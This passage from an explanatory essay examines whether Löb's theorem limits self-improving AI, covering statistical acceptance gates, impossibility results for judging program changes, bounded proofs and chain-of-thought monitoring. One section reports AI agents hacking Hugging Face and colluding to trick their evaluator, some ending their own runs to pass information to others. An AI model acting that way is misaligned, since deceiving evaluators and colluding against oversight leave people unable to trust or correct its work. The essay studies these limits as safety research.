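2. The old and new versions attempt the same tasks with the same random seeds.
3. The controller calculates a lower limit on the average gain, at a stated level of confidence.
4. It subtracts an allowance for the way the change alters the data used to judge it.
5. It accepts the change if the result is above zero or below it by no more than a small tolerance. Otherwise the old version stays.

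The controller records each decision in a certificate that people can audit later. "Anytime-valid" means that the lower limit stays correct however often the controller checks the results. An ordinary statistical test fixes the number of trials in advance, so a system that used one but kept checking and stopped at the first good result would get false positives too often.

The controller also has to ration its errors. If δ₀ is the chance it may take of ever accepting a bad change by bad luck, the kth change to reach the full test gets the share

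δₖ = δ₀ / (3.39 · k · log²(k + 1)),

and all the shares together add up to δ₀. With δ₀ at 5 per cent, the first change gets about 3.1 per cent, the tenth 0.026 per cent and the thousandth 0.00003 per cent. This is less demanding than it looks. For a gain of a given size, the amount of testing grows roughly with the logarithm of 1/δₖ, so the thousandth change needs only a little over four times as much testing as the first. In Dewey's example, a thousand rewrites with a one per cent risk each almost certainly spoiled the goal. A shrinking share of the error budget avoids that arithmetic without any proof about the rewrites.

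However, the tolerance in step 5 lets the controller accept small losses, and a thousand of these can add up to a large one even if no test gives a misleading result. The guarantee also rests on theorems that assume the data come from outside the system, but here the system helps produce them. Sengupta points out that a theorem's conclusion may still be true when its conditions are not met, although the theorem no longer guarantees it, and leaves it as a conjecture that the guarantee survives here.

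Sengupta tried the design on 52 programming tasks. In single runs, the number solved rose from 24 to 28 with one language model and from 29 to 34 with another. Sengupta left the gate for harness changes out of these runs because it took too long, so the gains are not evidence that the gate works.

A smaller check within the same project shows how testing can rule out a plausible repair. Roughly half of the proposed code edits failed to apply, and most of the failing edits referred to code that an earlier patch had already replaced. The failures had appeared to come from plus and minus signs, which the model seemed to have copied from the notation programmers use for changes. When the system tried stripping out the signs on 34 recorded failures, the change fixed none of them.

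| Assumption | Gödel machine | Darwin Gödel Machine | Sengupta's design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act-on-proof | For rewrites only | No, it uses benchmark scores | No, it uses statistical tests |
| Same-theory | At the start | No theory, but the same frozen models | No theory, but the same frozen model |
| One-rule | No | No, only new versions need a score | No, only changes to the system need a certificate |
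| Goal | Expected utility | Benchmark score | Average reward between 0 and 1 |
| No-foresight | Yes | Only for tasks outside the benchmark | Only for tasks outside the test |

As the last row shows, testing has the advantage that a tester can watch the successor work on some tasks, whereas the parent in the derivation could not. The tester then assumes that the successor will do about as well on other tasks. Löb's theorem does not restrict that assumption, but the assumption is reliable only to the extent that the two sets of tasks are similar.

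### What an automatic gate cannot guarantee

A different theorem does restrict testing. Moser and colleagues define a gate as any program that reads an old agent and a proposed new one, always halts, and either accepts or rejects the change. A gate is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts every improvement. With the score described above, no gate can be both sound and complete.

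Suppose the old program outputs 0, and the new program q runs the gate on the pair of the old program and q itself, then behaves in a way that contradicts the verdict.

- If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0. It is no improvement, so the gate is not sound.
- If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1. It is an improvement, so the gate is not complete.

A standard theorem of Stephen Kleene's guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way. The argument works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour, as long as some behaviours score higher than others.

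Several natural repairs also fail. Requiring the gate only to find one improvement in a list of proposals, instead of judging each proposal correctly, doesn't help because whoever writes the list can include a program like q and fill the rest with copies of the old program. Letting the gate toss coins and be wrong up to a third of the time doesn't help either. If it halts on every sequence of tosses, an ordinary program can try them all and return the more probable answer. Keeping the gate secret makes a program like q harder to find, but the program still exists.

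Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their first result is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, which says that no program can decide any non-trivial question about what programs compute. Their contribution is to state the limit for self-improvement and to show that it no longer holds when the score counts only what a program does within a fixed number of steps and the list of proposals is finite. A gate can then run every proposal and judge its score correctly. The program q is no longer a problem, because it would have to run the gate, which takes more than the fixed number of steps.

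#### When every accepted change makes things worse

A verdict that is correct about the measured score, which counts only tasks solved within a time limit, may still be wrong about the true score, which counts tasks solved at any speed and is the one that matters. Suppose an agent solves ten tasks, all too slowly for the limit, so its measured score is 0 and its true score is 10. The next version solves one task within the limit, eight too slowly and one not at all, so its measured score rises to 1 and its true score falls to 9. If each later version also speeds up one task and loses another, then after five changes in total the measured score has risen to 5 and the true score has fallen to 5.

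The gate's verdicts on the measured score were all correct, and no program tried to deceive it. Rationing statistical errors would not have helped, because there were none. Occasional tests with a longer time limit, which Moser and colleagues recommend, would have revealed the loss. It is not known how fast the true score can fall when the proposals adapt to the schedule of the longer tests.

#### How this limit differs from Löb's

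Moser and colleagues mention the Löbian obstacle as a related problem. A parent can avoid that obstacle by using a stronger theory than its successor's, but no choice of theory helps against the program q, because their result covers every gate that a computer can run.

Giving up completeness, by contrast, makes the gate's task trivial, since a gate that rejects everything is sound. The Löbian parent has already given up completeness, because it may refuse any successor it cannot prove safe. The problem is that it cannot approve one particular successor even when approval would be correct.

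The difference is clearest with proofs. According to Moser and colleagues, a gate that demands proofs is sound by construction if the proof system is sound. A designer who believes in the proof system can accept that condition, but the parent would have to prove the system's soundness within the system itself, which Löb's theorem rules out.

### Laboratories and automated reviewers

People judge each new large AI model from outside, so the companies that build these models are not in the parent's position. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) describes the usual stages of development: define the desired behaviour, find a way to measure it, train the system, test it and deploy it. If the system fails in use, developers return to an earlier stage. No stage requires a proof that the model will behave well.

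Reading a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working on a problem, is often the only way engineers can follow how it reaches its conclusions. Levine says that safety practice therefore relies on monitoring this text, and warns that newer models can increasingly reason without it. Monitoring gives engineers weaker assurance than the parent had in the derivation, where it could prove from the successor's program that the successor acts only on proofs. No engineer can establish from a model's weights that it acts only for the reasons it writes down.

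A judged system can also attack its judge. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents took part in hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) cites reports by OpenAI and the evaluation group METR that describe agents working together to trick their evaluator. Some ended their own runs to get information for others. Their approach was a cruder version of the one in the theorem, where the program q uses its judge's verdict against the judge.

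Moser and colleagues note that the theorem about gates does not cover a gate that consults a person. Löb's theorem also does not limit people who judge a machine by their own reasons. Both exceptions apply less as machines take over the judging. In some automated research systems, one language model proposes ideas and runs experiments, and a second model or a fixed set of rules reviews the results. If the reviewer is a copy of the model under review, the arrangement comes closer to meeting the same-theory assumption.

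Language models that review their own work only loosely resemble a Löbian parent. The parent cannot approve a sound successor, while the models approve bad work too easily. According to Zhang and colleagues, language models that lack outside feedback often fail to correct their own mistakes, and may do worse after revising their work.

### Whether limited resources remove the obstacle

Every real machine stops searching for proofs at some point, which raises the question of whether the obstacle arises only for agents with unlimited time. Let □ₖφ mean "φ has a proof of at most k symbols", and suppose the successor in the register example accepts only proofs of at most 1,000 symbols.

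A fixed limit of 1,000 symbols on proof length removes the obstacle in principle. Let □₁₀₀₀φ mean that φ has a proof in T of at most 1,000 symbols. T proves □₁₀₀₀φ → φ for every φ. If such a proof exists, T proves φ and therefore the implication. If none exists, T proves that □₁₀₀₀φ is false by a finite check of every text up to that length, and the implication follows. Löb's theorem does not apply because the first derivability condition, that T proves □₁₀₀₀φ whenever it proves φ, fails for any theorem whose shortest proof is longer than 1,000 symbols.

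A proof that checks every text is very long, because an alphabet of 100 symbols gives 10²⁰⁰⁰ texts of exactly 1,000 symbols. Cleverer proofs are far shorter. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) gives the known limits for the sentence "T has no proof of a contradiction with at most m symbols". The length of its shortest proof in T grows no faster than some fixed power of m, and at least as fast as some smaller positive power of m. The lower limit also implies Gödel's second theorem. If T proved its own consistency, it could prove each such sentence by adding little more than the digits of m to that proof, and for large m the result would be shorter than the lower limit allows.

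For a goal that a finite calculation can settle, trust of this kind is roughly what the parent needs. Whether a chain of agents can use it depends on exactly how many symbols a parent needs to vouch for its successor. Suppose that vouching for a successor whose proofs are limited to k symbols took k² symbols. A parent with a limit of a million could vouch for a successor with a limit of 1,000, which could vouch for one with a limit of about 31, and the chain would end soon after. This is the plain stack again, with proof lengths in place of theories. If vouching took fewer than k symbols, parent and successor could have equal limits. The bounds just given allow either case. Duclaux and colleagues leave open a similar question, whether a system can prove its own consistency up to nearly k symbols in only slightly more than k symbols.

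#### One argument for every limit

A parent would rather have one argument that covers successors with any limit. If φ does not mention k, the claim "for every k, □ₖφ → φ" is just □φ → φ, because every proof has some length, and Löb's theorem applies as before. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, deals with sentences that do mention k. In simplified form, the theorem says:

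**If T proves that □ₖφ(k) → φ(k) for every k, then T proves φ(k) for every k above some threshold.**

Let aₖ be the sentence "the successor with limit k writes 1 and 1". Suppose this successor acts exactly when it finds a proof of aₖ → G with at most k symbols.

1. Suppose T proves □ₖ(aₖ → G) → (aₖ → G) for every k.
2. By Critch's theorem, T has one general proof that aₖ → G holds for every k above some threshold.
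3. To get the proof for one particular k, T adds little more than the digits of k. If k is large enough, the result fits within k symbols.
4. The successor with that limit finds the proof and acts. T can check this, so T ⊢ aₖ and therefore T ⊢ G.
5. T also proves that writing 1 and 1 prevents G, so T is inconsistent.

A consistent T therefore cannot provide the general argument. Limited resources remove the obstacle for each limit separately, with a drawback, but not for all limits at once.

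Critch developed the theorem to show that programs can cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Critch's program FairBot reads the other player's code and cooperates if it finds a proof, within k symbols, that the other will cooperate. When two copies play each other, if there is a short enough proof that both cooperate, both find it and cooperate. T can prove this for every k, so by the theorem both copies cooperate once k is large enough. The agents that kept going because each first looked for a proof of continuing used Löb's theorem in much the same way.

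#### How large the limit must be

The proof of Critch's theorem needs a bounded version of the third derivability condition. If φ has a proof of k symbols, T must be able to prove that fact without using too many more symbols. Critch expected the number of symbols needed to be proportional to k in real theorem provers, but did not establish it for a particular system. Duclaux and colleagues proved that, for a concrete version of PA, the number grows no faster than a polynomial of degree 16, and they checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics. This bound is enough for Critch's conclusion because the argument uses the condition only on proofs that are very short compared with k.

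Critch's theorem does not give a usable limit. The length of a short proof is at least on the order of log k, and (log₂ k)¹⁶ stays above k until k passes about 10³². This rough figure ignores constants and comes from a generous upper bound, so the true threshold may be far lower. But Duclaux and colleagues calculate no threshold, and Levine lists the exact cost of the bounded theorem as an open problem. We therefore don't know how large the help or harm that the theorem implies would be for the programs people actually run.

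### The dispute over relevance

Critics of the obstacle can argue that systems in use fail every assumption in the comparison above. These systems do not construct proofs about their successors, and their goals are scores. They also have no fixed theory. A language model has no list of axioms, and even a frozen model has no fixed set of beliefs, because the environment may supply further information, as *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* notes. Löb's theorem needs a predicate that satisfies the derivability conditions, and nobody has shown that a model's approval of its own work satisfies them.

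No evidence supports the Löbian obstacle as an explanation of what holds present systems back. Zhang and colleagues find that self-improvement levels off, often after a few rounds, and attribute this to unreliable feedback and the loss of variety when models train on their own output. A system that trusted itself completely would still have both problems.

Defenders first reply that a long run of changes requires more confidence than tests can give. Suppose a designer wants a thousand rewrites to carry a total risk of disaster below one per cent. Each rewrite may then carry a risk of about 1 in 100,000. To be 95 per cent sure of that from tests alone, the designer needs about 300,000 tests of each rewrite without a disaster, under conditions like those in which the system will work. Sengupta's error budget limits how often the gate errs by chance, but it does not lower this number, because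 there must still be enough tests to catch a rare disaster.

This reply, supported by the example of the ten tasks, shows that testing falls short, but not that proof would do better. A proof covers every case, but only for a property that someone can state exactly, and nobody can write "this language model will cause no disaster" as an exact statement about the model's weights.

Defenders also argue that the formal agents isolate a problem for any reasoner that trusts itself, since it must use its own thinking to judge whether that thinking is reliable. An agent may approve a successor because the successor thinks as it does, but that is a good reason only if the agent's own thinking is reliable. Dropping proofs does not remove the problem, since even the agents in the 2025 tiling theorems need an assumption that their later choices will be good. This is a fair defence of the obstacle as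 theory, but it gives a designer no estimate of how much a practical system loses. A laboratory that can judge a model by independent evidence also does not have to rely on the model's trust in itself.

#### Cheaper proofs

The critics' case rests partly on the work that proofs require, and that work is decreasing. In 2019, Kumar's team found that proving a result about several steps of self-reflection in a toy setting was a massive undertaking. The more recent Lean development by Duclaux and colleagues runs to about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. They designed the definitions and main statements, and AI agents wrote most of the rest in about two months. A person who wants to rely on this work does not have to read all of it, because Lean checks the proofs and the meaning of the results depends on ten definitions.

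Proofs that are easy to produce help most with parts of a system that have an exact specification, such as a proof checker, an operating system or the rules for which files an agent may change. They do not show whether the specification is the right one. Levine describes a hypothetical case in which an AI tool gives a mathematician a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician needed.

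If proofs become easy enough to produce, designers may well start to require them for some kinds of self-modification, and more systems will then meet the act-on-proof assumption. The obstacle need not arise as long as a fixed checker inspects every proof. It returns when designers want the system to replace that checker with a stronger one, or to build machines that act without the checker.
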